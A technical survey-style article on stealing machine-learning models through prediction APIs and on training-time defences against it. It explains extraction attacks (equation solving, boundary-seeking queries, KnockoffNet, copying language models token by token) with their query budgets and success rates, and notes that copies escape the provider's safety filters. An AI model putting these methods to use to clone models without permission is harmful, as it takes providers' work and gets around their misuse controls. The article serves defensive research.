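# Protecting a machine-learning API from theft and misuse, from training to serving

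## What an API reveals, and what it means to steal or misuse a model

A machine-learning API (application programming interface) lets other people's software use an organisation's model without receiving a copy of it. Here, "provider" means the organisation that owns the model and sells or gives access to it, and "client" means anyone who sends queries, honest or not. The client's program sends an input over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and return the output, usually for a small fee. Companies sell image recognition, fraud scoring and general-purpose language models this way. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, attribute the appeal to cost, since the client can use a good model without buying hardware or hiring specialists.

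Every answer from a prediction API reveals a little about how the model behaves, and a client who collects enough answers can train a second model to behave in much the same way. Researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) point out in *PRADA* that even if a provider secures the model against physical theft, the API stays open because clients need it. A client can also do harm with the provider's model directly, without copying it, for instance by asking a language model for help with a cyberattack. Providers can defend against both kinds of abuse, and how useful each defence is depends on what an answer contains and what the abuser wants from it.

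### What comes back from a query

Take a model that sorts images into $K$ classes. For each image it computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. Suppose the classes are cat, lynx and dog. A photo with logits 2, 1 and 0 gets probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Another photo, with logits 5, 2 and 0, gets 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. An API that returns only the chosen class, called a hard label, returns "cat" for both photos. An API that returns all three probabilities, called a soft label, also lets the client see that the first photo is much closer to the border between "cat" and "lynx" than the second.

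A soft label reveals every difference between logits, up to rounding, because dividing one probability by another cancels the softmax denominator, so $\ln(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$. With 256 classes, a hard label carries at most 8 bits, while a soft label contains 255 independent numbers.

Real services fall between these extremes. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) order them by how much they disclose in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*: the top label alone, the top label with its score, the scores of the few most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. Detailed answers were normal in 2016. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision probabilities along with the label.

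A language model also uses softmax, but over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). It produces a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. If the API returns only the text, the client sees a long sequence of hard labels, one per token. Some models also write a reasoning trace, the text before the final answer, and a client who can read it gets the intermediate steps as well as the result.

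### What counts as theft, and what does not

Model extraction means building a copy of a target model, or recovering parts of it, by querying its API. A copy, also called a substitute, a surrogate or a clone, is a model trained on the target model's answers without permission.

Copying a model through its API differs from stealing the weights file, which holds the numbers that training produced. An intruder who takes that file from the provider's servers has the model itself and needs no queries. A copier generally cannot recover the same numbers, even in principle. Jagielski and colleagues explain why for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights going into one unit by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out of it by the same number leaves every answer unchanged. Many different weight files therefore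 behave identically, and no set of queries can tell them apart. At best, a copier can get a functionally equivalent model, one that agrees with the target on every input. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for small two-layer networks whose API returned logits at 64-bit precision. For larger networks, copiers mostly settle for a looser match.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it is legitimate with the owner's permission. Companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The training step is nearly the same in theft, though the starting position usually differs. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) note in *Knockoff Nets* that someone doing ordinary distillation has the larger model's logits and the true labels for the training data, whereas their attacker has only images of its own choosing and the probabilities the model returns. But what separates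 theft from legitimate distillation is the owner's permission, and a query does not show whether the sender has it.

Misuse means getting harmful help from the target model itself, without needing a second model. A single answer can do all the damage, whereas copying does its damage through many answers that are each worth almost nothing to the copier. A defence that watches a client for a thousand queries before acting might therefore be quite good against copying but useless against misuse.

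Model theft and misuse can each make the other easier. Tramèr and colleagues list three motives for extraction: to avoid paying per query, to learn about private training data, and to find inputs that evade a spam or malware filter. In the last case, the attacker uses the copy to prepare an attack on the original. A copied language model also runs on the copier's machines, where the provider's filters on queries and answers do not apply.

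Three clients show where these definitions bite.

- A benchmark tester sends ten thousand exam questions in an afternoon, many of them odd, and stores every answer. The tester trains nothing, so this is not extraction, though the traffic may look exactly like it. If the tester publishes the answers and a stranger trains on them without permission, the stranger has made a copy without ever sending a query.
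- A reseller buys access and passes other people's queries through its own account. That may break the provider's terms, but forwarding is neither copying nor misuse. A reseller that keeps the transcripts and sells them to someone building a rival model is supplying a copier. One that forwards requests for harmful help is a channel for misuse.
- A customer buys 20,000 answers and trains a small model on them to sort its own support tickets. Here everything turns on what the provider allows. With permission this is distillation. Without it, the small model is a copy, even though the customer paid for each answer and wanted only a sliver of what the target model can do.

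In all three cases, the deciding fact is either something the client does after receiving the answers or something in a contract. The provider sees only queries and accounts, so it has to guess the rest.

### Two ways to measure a copy

Someone copying a model may want the copy to be good at the task, or to behave like the target model, mistakes included. Accuracy measures the first goal as the share of test inputs that the copy answers correctly. Fidelity measures the second as the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. A copy can score high on one measure and lower on the other. Suppose the target classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and two copies perform as follows.

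| Out of 100 test images | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Target right, copy right | 88 | 86 |
| Target right, copy wrong | 2 | 4 |
| Target wrong, copy wrong in the same way | 9 | 1 |
| Target wrong, copy wrong in another way | 1 | 2 |
| Target wrong, copy right | 0 | 7 |
| **Accuracy** | **88%** | **93%** |
| **Fidelity** | **97%** | **87%** |

Copy B is a better product than both Copy A and the original, but Copy A is more useful for finding images that will fool the target. High fidelity limits how much a copy's accuracy can differ from the target's. If the two disagree on 3% of inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most 3 percentage points. High accuracy is a much weaker guarantee of fidelity.

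Fidelity is also harder to maximize. In 2019, Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained classifiers of clothing images (the Fashion-MNIST dataset) on the same labelled data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The resulting models agreed with the target on about 93.4% of test images. Matching the target's starting weights and example order raised this only to 93.7%, because the graphics processors add some randomness. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the highest agreement reached by a copier with the training data and settings. That figure applies only to Fashion-MNIST, where the models were about 90% accurate. On photographs of house numbers, an easier task, copies in the 2019 paper reached 97.6% agreement.

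A copy's accuracy also doesn't show how much its maker took from the original model. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked a classifier that its owner had trained on a billion Instagram images. They had it label all 1.3 million images in ImageNet, a public collection, and trained their larger network on the answers. The correct class was among the copy's top five guesses 94.3% of the time. The same network trained on ImageNet's own free labels reached 93.7%, so the attacker could have achieved nearly the same accuracy without the API.

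### Solving for a model outright

The simplest copying attack needs no training at all. Logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, takes $d$ input numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + \beta)}}$$

If the API returns $p$, the client can undo the squeezing:

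$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + \beta$$

The client chose the $x$ values and can compute the left side, so each query yields one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns. If none of the equations follows from the others, $d+1$ queries are enough to find all the unknowns.

Suppose a logistic regression model has two inputs. The query (0, 0) returns 0.6225, (1, 0) returns 0.9241 and (0, 1) returns 0.3775. Inverting the logistic function turns these outputs into 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first value is the bias, $\beta$. Subtracting it from the other two gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$, so the client now has the whole model.

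Tramèr and colleagues did this for logistic regressions on a range of public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies chose the same class as the originals on every input tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's minimum price of the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, a copy cost under ten cents. The cost did not depend on how much data the owner had trained on, which is a problem for a provider hoping to recover the cost of an expensive training run through query fees. They also extracted perfectly matching models from Amazon's and BigML's live services, though they had set up the target models in their own accounts.

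Hiding the probabilities makes stealing a model much harder but not impossible. For example, a logistic regression might take a single input between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" above some threshold. Two queries give the threshold exactly if the API returns probabilities. With only yes/no labels, a client who always asks about the midpoint of the remaining range needs ten queries to find the threshold to within a thousandth, and a client who asks about random points needs roughly a thousand. In experiments with richer models, Tramèr and colleagues still matched the target on more than 99% of inputs using labels alone, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

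Solving equations does not work on large neural networks, because the equations are non-linear and can have millions of unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries to copy a network with only 2,225 parameters almost perfectly. They had another method for neural networks, which starts from random points in the input space and then searches between them. Juuti and colleagues tried it on a recogniser of handwritten digits with at least 486,000 parameters. After 102,400 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 6.3% of real digits, which is worse than guessing. Random points in the space of all images look like static, so the target's answers to them give little information about how it classifies digits.

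### Queries near the decision boundary

So the queries have to be informative. One approach is to query close to the point where the answer changes, as in the threshold example above. In a classifier with many inputs, that point becomes a surface called the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different labels. Two very similar images on opposite sides of the boundary give a much more precise location for it than an image deep inside the "cat" region.

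JBDA-TR (Jacobian-based dataset augmentation with targeted random steps) is Juuti and colleagues' version of this idea, built on an earlier attack. The attacker asks the target model to label a few real images of the right kind, then trains a rough copy on them. Next, the attacker alters each image slightly, in a direction that moves the copy's answer towards another class picked at random. The attacker calculates this direction from the copy because the target's internals are hidden. The target labels the altered images, the copy trains on the enlarged set, and another round begins. The random choice of class improves on the earlier attack, which always moved images towards the nearest other class and, after a round or two, began to produce new images that overlapped with one another.

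On handwritten digits, the copy already had 82.9% agreement with the target after the first 100 queries, all of them real images, and reached 97.9% after 102,400. On German traffic signs, agreement rose only from 32.0% with real images alone to 47.6% after about 110,000 queries. Randomly shifting the colours of the images did better, at 62.5%. The boundary-seeking queries were clearly better on Juuti and colleagues' other measure, which was how often an image altered to make the copy give a chosen wrong answer had the same effect on the target. This fits a remark in *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, that such attacks aim to approximate the boundary and give less accurate copies than other methods.

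*CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) added a second way to reduce the number of queries. The attacker starts with a large network that someone else has already trained on public images and retrains only its last few layers. The network can already detect edges, textures and shapes, so the attacker needs the target's answers only to learn how those features map to the target's classes. Yu and colleagues combined this with altered images chosen because the classifier's confidence in them was lowest. They tested the attack on services from Microsoft, Face++, IBM, Google and Clarifai, and report high accuracy from about 3,000 queries, compared with roughly 7,000 to 111,000 for the earlier attacks they list. The comparison is loose because those attacks had different targets, but one would expect starting with a pre-trained network to greatly reduce the number of queries.

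### Ordinary photographs of other things

Orekondy and colleagues' attack, usually called KnockoffNet, sends the target ordinary photographs from a large public collection instead of the carefully designed queries used in earlier attacks. It then trains a copy on the probabilities the target returns. The attacker does not know what data the owner used, how the network is built, or even what the classes mean.

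The four target models recognised 256 kinds of everyday object, 200 bird species, 67 kinds of indoor scene and 5 grades of diabetic eye disease. With 60,000 randomly chosen photographs, the copies reached between 81% and 96% of the targets' accuracy. The copy of the bird classifier identified 68.0% of birds correctly, against the target's 76.5%, even though it was trained on almost no pictures of most of the species. Only about 1% of them had a matching category in ImageNet, from which the attacker drew the photographs.

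This works because a soft label describes any image by its resemblance to the target's classes. Shown a photograph of something that is not a bird, the bird classifier still has to spread its probability over 200 species, and it does so according to colours, textures and shapes. A single label of this kind is nonsense as a description of the photograph. Tens of thousands of them together show how the target weighs visual features. The copy trains by minimising the cross-entropy between the target's probabilities $y_k$ and its own $\hat{y}_k$,

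$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \ln \hat{y}_k$$

so every class with a non-zero probability contributes to the lesson. With a hard label, all terms but one vanish.

Studies differ on how much probabilities help an attacker copy a model. On the 256-class target, Orekondy and colleagues' copies trained on labels alone had 76 to 84% of the accuracy they reached with full probabilities. Juuti and colleagues found that probabilities added only 0 to 3 percentage points of agreement. The most likely explanation is the difference in queries. Juuti and colleagues sent real digits to a digit classifier, which tends to put nearly all the probability on one class, so the label already contains most of the information. For a photograph that belongs to none of the classes, most of the information is in how the probability is spread across them. Hiding probabilities should therefore hinder an attacker with irrelevant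 images much more than one with relevant images.

Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that describes faces. The queries cost them $30, and the copies reached 76 to 82% of the service's performance. Their method, KnockoffNet, is still a standard test. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two attacks.

### What the attacker is assumed to have

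Results like these depend heavily on what the researchers assume about the attacker. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examined KnockoffNet, describes an attacker who knows nothing about the target's design, data or purpose, but has unlimited computing power, a good pre-trained network to build on, and an API that always returns the complete list of probabilities.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | Queries | Result |
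|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solving (Tramèr and colleagues) | The type of model; precise probabilities | 41 on average | Perfect match on tested inputs |
| JBDA-TR (Juuti and colleagues) | Ten real images per class; the target's architecture | 102,400 to 110,880 | 97.9% agreement on digits, 47.6% on traffic signs |
| CloudLeak (Yu and colleagues) | Some images of the right kind; pre-trained networks | About 3,000 | High accuracy on commercial services |
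| KnockoffNet (Orekondy and colleagues) | Public photographs; a pre-trained network; full probabilities | 60,000 | 81 to 96% of the target's accuracy |

An attacker's query budget is the number of queries they can afford, or can send before someone stops them. In image experiments it is usually between 10,000 and 100,000. For example, *A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows the JBDA-TR and CloudLeak attacks about 10,000 queries against classifiers of digits and clothing, and about 100,000 against classifiers of colour photographs. It allows KnockoffNet between 13,000 and 60,000. Orekondy and colleagues quote a price of $1 to $2 per thousand queries for image services, so even 100,000 queries would cost no more than $200.

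Some attackers have no images and generate their queries from scratch with a second network. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) puts the number of queries they need in the millions, compared with thousands for KnockoffNet. Jagielski and colleagues, by contrast, copied a classifier of small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) with only 250 queries. Their copy was 88.0% accurate, compared with 95.8% for the target and 86.5% for a copy made by ordinary training on 4,000 answers. Their attacker had all 50,000 of the target's training images, without the labels, and used a method that learns from both labelled and unlabelled images. Few real attackers would have that data. Still, the result makes it harder to set a safe limit on queries per client, because the limit depends on what data the client already has.

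### Copying a language model

The same method works for text. The attacker collects prompts, sends them to the target model, stores the answers, and trains another language model to produce those answers token by token. The technique is older than chatbots. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) lists a 2020 paper on extracting models that were built on BERT, an early language model, and served through APIs. Zhao and colleagues cite later work that came close to matching the performance of GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, with few resources. By 2025 and 2026, large copying campaigns were targeting language models.

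When a model answers in text, each answer contains far more than one label. Ten thousand answers of 500 tokens each give the copier five million token choices to train on. The copier normally starts from a capable open model that already handles grammar and common facts, as the CloudLeak attacker starts from a network already trained on images. The copier then uses the target's answers to add skills the open model lacks, such as programming or long chains of reasoning. The queries can also look ordinary. An attacker probing an image classifier near its boundary sends doctored pictures, but someone copying a model's programming ability can send the same kinds of programming questions as paying customers.

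Fidelity is harder to define for language models, since two correct answers can share hardly a sentence. Scores on a set of tasks are easier to compare, so a copy of a language model is judged mostly on accuracy. The copier wants the model's ability and has little reason to care whether the copy makes the same mistakes.

### What copying requires, and where a provider can act

Attacks that train a copy of a model all need informative queries, informative answers, and enough of both. The attack on the digit recogniser failed because querying it with random points revealed too little. Hiding probabilities makes each answer less informative, and capping queries limits how many answers an attacker can collect. An attacker who is short of one requirement can often make up for it with another. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, made up for missing probabilities by sending up to a hundred times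 as many queries.

A provider can act against model copying at four stages, and Jiang and colleagues designed their defence, AMAO, to cover all of them. Before the API opens, the provider can use training-time hardening, which changes how the target model is trained so that copies perform worse or need more queries. When queries arrive, the provider can use query-time detection, in which it tries to judge from the queries or the account's behaviour whether the client is attacking. When answers go out, it can use response alteration, which means changing, coarsening or withholding them to make them less useful to a copier. After a suspected copy has appeared on the market, the provider can test it for an ownership mark, a planted or natural trait of the target model that shows up in models trained on its answers. A layer is a single defence at one of these stages.

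The provider can act against misuse only on the first three occasions. It can train the model to refuse, block a harmful query, or withhold a harmful answer. Once the client has read the answer, there is no copy of the model for the provider to find and test.

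## Training a model so that copies come out worse

Training-time hardening changes the target model itself, so the provider doesn't have to guess who is attacking, but any loss of accuracy affects honest clients as well as copiers. The provider also has to choose the defence before seeing an attack, and most of the methods below work well against one sort of copier and badly against another.

### Adversarial training

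Jiang and colleagues harden their models with adversarial training, a technique that other researchers developed against a different threat. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training adds such inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data. The goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{r \in S} L(\theta,\, x+r,\, y)\right]$$

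Here $x$ is an image from the data $D$, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $L$ is a loss that is large when the model is wrong. The change $r$ comes from a set $S$ of permitted changes, usually ones too small to notice. The inner maximum finds the change that raises the loss most on this image, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even with that change. In practice, trainers approximate the inner step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this repeatedly in small steps, bringing the total change back into $S$ whenever it leaves. With ten PGD steps, each update of the weights takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

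The copying attacks JBDA-TR and CloudLeak make their informative queries near the decision boundary in much the same way, by nudging real images towards another class. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training images. Suppose the boundary used to lie 3 brightness steps from a cat photo and now lies 10 steps away. An attacker who moves the photo 5 steps towards "lynx" used to get "cat" for the original and "lynx" for the altered image, but now gets "cat" for both and learns little. Jiang and colleagues argue that the attacker must then send more queries to find images that cross the boundary, which also makes the attack easier to detect.

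One weakness in this argument is that the attacker chooses the step size. An attacker who suspects hardening can move images by 12 steps instead, which distorts them more but does not necessarily take more queries. Jiang and colleagues tested attackers who knew about each of their other defences, but not one who knew about the adversarial training, because they argued that the knowledge would not help.

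They report that copies of the hardened models were always less accurate than copies of ordinary ones, though the difference was smaller when the API returned probabilities. *RADEP* (Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system built on the same plan and gives figures for adversarial training alone under the JBDA-TR attack. ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet.

| Copy's accuracy (%) | Hard labels: ordinary target | Hard labels: hardened target | Soft labels: ordinary target | Soft labels: hardened target |
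|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 91.23 | 88.93 | 95.58 | 91.89 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 79.33 | 77.87 | 81.44 | **82.51** |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 42.80 | 42.05 | 43.97 | 43.14 |
| ImageNette | 51.27 | 47.22 | 55.76 | 54.86 |

Copies of the hardened models lose an average of 2.1 percentage points of accuracy with hard labels and 1.1 with soft labels. Chakraborty and colleagues write that these copies are consistently less accurate, but the clothing copy trained on soft labels improved by about a point. Some of the falls are also too small to mean much. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so each accuracy measured on it is uncertain by about half a point from sampling alone, and the table doesn't report variation across repeated runs. On this evidence, adversarial training hinders copying slightly. The training took between 8.5 minutes for digits and 200 minutes for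 ImageNette.

### When hardening helps the copier

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained classifiers of digits, small photographs and house numbers, with and without adversarial examples of various strengths, and attacked all of them with KnockoffNet. The attacker sent ordinary images of other things (ImageNet photographs, or clothing for the digit classifier), received the target's probability for every class, and trained a copy with a different architecture.

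The house-number experiment compared one ordinary target with eight hardened against adversarial examples. After 15,000 queries, the copy of the ordinary target was 57.2% accurate, while copies of the hardened targets ranged from 59.4% to 65.4%. After 25,000 queries, the figures were 71.7% for the ordinary target's copy and 72.1% to 78.1% for the others. By 50,000, the advantage of copying a hardened target had nearly gone, at 84.3% against 84.1% to 86.8%. Across all the datasets, copies of hardened models reportedly reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement of copies of ordinary ones, with less than three quarters of the queries. The copies also inherited the targets' resistance to adversarial examples, so the copier got the benefit of the provider's extra training without having to do it.

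Part of the conflict comes from differences in the attackers' queries. The argument for hardening concerns an attacker who tries to push images over the decision boundary, whereas KnockoffNet learns from the probabilities the target gives to unrelated photographs. Adversarial training probably makes those probabilities change more gradually between similar images, and a gradual function is easier to learn from few examples. That would explain why the gain was largest at small query budgets. It also fits with the weaker protection that Jiang and colleagues found for soft labels, and with the one reversal in Chakraborty and colleagues' table.

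This doesn't fully settle the question, because Jiang and colleagues also ran KnockoffNet with soft labels and still found that copies of hardened models were worse. Their copies had the same architecture as the target, and their attacker had 50,000 to 60,000 queries for the two datasets that both papers used. In that range, Khaled and colleagues' advantage on house numbers was already shrinking.

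The hardening method may also have differed. Khaled and colleagues generated adversarial examples, added them to the training set and retrained, which is milder than searching for new worst-case changes throughout training. Their hardened house-number classifiers were slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, whereas Jiang and colleagues report a slight loss of accuracy. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most.

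Adversarial training may still be worthwhile for its original purpose. There is some evidence that it also protects against copying when the API returns only labels and the attacker crafts queries near the decision boundary. If the API returns full probabilities, it could easily help the attacker. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites Khaled and colleagues' result as an example of a defence against one threat weakening protection against another.

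### Ensembles that disagree about strange images

*Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) introduces a defence, usually called EDM, that aims to make a model harder to copy by removing the smoothness in its answers that can help a copier. The provider trains several classifiers that agree on the images the service is meant for and disagree on everything else, then sends each query to just one of them. A copier who sends unrelated photographs therefore gets answers that change abruptly from one image to the next, with no sensible pattern for the copy to learn.

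The $N$ classifiers $f_1, \dots, f_N$ train together on the loss

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_i(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda_D \,\ln \sum_{a<b} \exp\Big(\cos\big(f_a(\tilde{x}),\, f_b(\tilde{x})\big)\Big)$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on a labelled image $x$ from the right domain. The second uses an unrelated image $\tilde{x}$ and compares two members' lists of probabilities by their cosine, which is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when the two members put all their probability on different classes. The logarithm of the summed exponentials smoothly approximates the largest of these similarities, so training pushes the most similar pair apart most strongly. The weight $\lambda_D$ sets how much disagreement matters relative to accuracy.

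The provider can't know which unrelated images a copier will send, so it chooses its own unrelated images for training. For the digit classifier, Kariyappa and colleagues trained on handwritten Japanese characters, and the disagreement carried over to the pictures of clothing that their attacker sent.

A small secret network, trained on a different classification task, processes each query, and its output determines which member answers. Slightly rotating or recolouring an image seldom changes that output, so an attacker can't easily collect every member's answer for the same image.

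With five members and 50,000 KnockoffNet queries, the copy's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 51.3% for the digit classifier, from 85.4% to 68.5% for the CIFAR-10 classifier, and from 69.9% to 30.2% for a classifier of 17 kinds of flower. Most of the drop comes from the members' disagreement, since five classifiers trained without the second term brought the CIFAR-10 copy down only to 84.3%. EDM also works when the API withholds probabilities, because the members disagree about labels too. With hard labels, the CIFAR-10 copy fell from 73.6% to 55.0%.

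Training and storage requirements grow fivefold. Serving needs hardly any more compute, because only one ensemble member answers each query. Accuracy for honest clients fell by less than half a point.

EDM depends on the copier's images being unlike the provider's. JBDA-TR starts from a few real images and alters them slightly, so EDM's members still mostly agree on them. When this attack used soft labels, EDM reduced the accuracy of the copied digit classifier from 89.8% to 73.1%, but the accuracy of the copied clothing classifier rose from 73.3% to 74.2%. The members would presumably disagree very little if the copier had plenty of images like the provider's.

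Kariyappa and colleagues also tested EDM against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and adjusts to it. This attacker sent five heavily distorted versions of each image and averaged the answers, hoping to reach several members of the ensemble and smooth out their differences. This took five times as many queries. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it raised the copy's accuracy from 41.2% to 51.0%, close to the 53.0% it would have reached without the defence. The flower copy recovered to 54.8%. On CIFAR-10 the copy got slightly worse, presumably because the distortions spoiled more answers than the averaging repaired. EDM therefore sometimes greatly reduces the accuracy a determined copier can reach, and sometimes mainly increases the number of queries they need.

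### Training against a simulated copier

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, object that copiers increasingly do have suitable images, because providers train large models on broad public data that anyone can collect. Their method trains the defended model against a simulated copier. It starts from an ordinary target model $f_t$ and trains a replacement $d$, which is what clients will actually query:

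$$\max_{d}\;\Big[U(f_t, d;\, P) - \lambda\, U(f_s, f_t;\, Q)\Big] \quad \text{where} \quad f_s = \arg\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\, L\big(f(x),\, d(x)\big)$$

$U$ measures how closely two models agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term rewards $d$ for matching the original on the provider's images $P$. The second penalises $d$ if a copy $f_s$, trained on $d$'s answers to the copier's images $Q$, matches the original. The problem is called bilevel because judging any candidate $d$ requires a second optimisation, in which the provider works out the best copy someone could make of $d$.

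The provider has neither the copier's images nor the time to train a complete copy at every step. Cheng and colleagues therefore replace $Q$ with cropped, flipped, warped and recoloured versions of the provider's own images, and alternate between updating a simulated copy and updating the defended model. In this version, the penalty depends on how well the copy matches $d$ rather than $f_t$.

The defense averages the probabilities from three defended models. Their architectures differ because copying works best when the copy's architecture matches the target's. Unlike in EDM, all three models process every query, so the defense requires extra computation after training as well as during it. Honest clients lost no accuracy in these tests. The defended CIFAR-10 model scored 95.5%, against 94.9% for the original.

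In their main tests, Cheng and colleagues used attackers who generate their images with a second network. They also tested MeCo, an earlier training-time defence aimed at such attackers. According to Wang and Luan, MeCo trains the target model on images altered by a perturbation generator, so that the model is robust to a range of shifts in the data. All the copies below have the same architecture.

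| Copy's accuracy (%) | Queries | No defence | MeCo | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft labels | 20 million | 87.4 | 51.7 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, hard labels | 8 million | 84.7 | 76.9 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100, soft labels | 200 million | 58.7 | 29.6 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-100, hard labels | 10 million | 72.6 | 59.3 | 55.8 |

Both defences do much less against the hard-label attack, which also differs from the soft-label one in using an image generator already trained on pictures of unrelated classes. On CIFAR-100, switching to the hard-label attack undoes nearly all of MISLEADER's benefit. The attacker's copy of the defended model reaches 55.8% accuracy, almost as high as the soft-label attacker's copy of the undefended model, with a twentieth of the queries. A provider that tested only the soft-label attack would badly overestimate its protection.

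MISLEADER also did better than EDM against KnockoffNet, holding copies to 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and 28.8% on CIFAR-100. However, the figures for EDM and the undefended model match Kariyappa and colleagues' to the second decimal, so they were evidently taken from that paper, which used a different network as its CIFAR-10 target. In the original set-up, the attacker's images also came from a different dataset from the target's. The results therefore don't establish that MISLEADER works against an attacker whose images resemble the target's training data, which is the kind of attacker it was designed to stop. Cheng and colleagues list adaptive attackers, the computation needed for training and larger datasets as topics for further work.

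A 2024 defence called Beowulf adds dummy classes, which match nothing real, during training. According to Wang and Luan, these reshape the model's decision boundaries in a way that misleads copies. Because the boundaries change, the defence should in principle affect even a copier who sees only labels, though a copier with many real images could still learn the parts that matter to customers. Wang and Luan rate defensive training in general as partially effective. They list its drawbacks as heavy computation, limited scalability and a possible loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

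### Teachers that are hard to learn from

In distillation, a model called the student trains on the answers of another model, called the teacher. *Undistillable* (2021) introduced the Nasty Teacher, a classifier that picks the right class about as often as an ordinary one but gives misleading probabilities to the other classes. For a cat photo, an ordinary classifier might give 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for lynx and 0.09 for dog, while a nasty one might give 0.52, 0.03 and 0.45. Both label the photo "cat", but a student that trains on the nasty teacher's probabilities learns that cats look more like dogs than lynxes.

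To produce such a model, the provider first trains an ordinary network and then trains the nasty one to classify correctly while differing from it as much as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\mathrm{CE}}(p_{\text{nasty}},\, y) \;-\; \omega\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{nasty}},\, p_{\text{ordinary}})$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The provider sets the amount of misdirection with the weight $\omega$. The method needs extra compute for a second network and a second round of training. Clients who use the probabilities, for instance to decide which cases a person should check, also receive the misleading numbers.

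A copier's obvious response is to ignore the probabilities and train on the labels, which are still correct. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) points out the same weakness in a defence that alters the probabilities after the model has computed them but keeps the top label. The copier then loses only the advantage of soft labels over hard ones, which is small with suitable images.

A copier can still learn from the spoiled probabilities. *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways of training a student that account for the misdirection, and reports that they increased what the student learned from a Nasty Teacher by up to 68.63%. This is a poor sign for the defence, because the provider fixes the misdirection at training time, and the copier can then store the answers and keep trying new methods on them.

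### Language models that resist distillation

The same idea has now reached language models. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, take a finished model and fine-tune it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R_{\text{task}}(s) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) \;+\; \eta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_C)\Big]$$

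$R_{\text{task}}$ rewards text $s$ that does the task well. The second part keeps the teacher being tuned, $\pi_\theta$, close to the original, $\pi_T$. The third compares $\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_C$, a small model that stands in for the future student. A negative $\eta$ moves the teacher towards the student and makes it easier to learn from, which suits a company distilling its own model, while a positive $\eta$ moves the teacher away from the student.

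For each token the teacher writes, the reward for moving away from the stand-in depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the stand-in's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the stand-in gives it 0.1, the token adds $\ln 6$, or about 1.8, but if both give it 0.6, it adds nothing. Tuning therefore shifts the teacher towards wordings that are likely for it and unlikely for the student, as far as the other two parts of the score allow.

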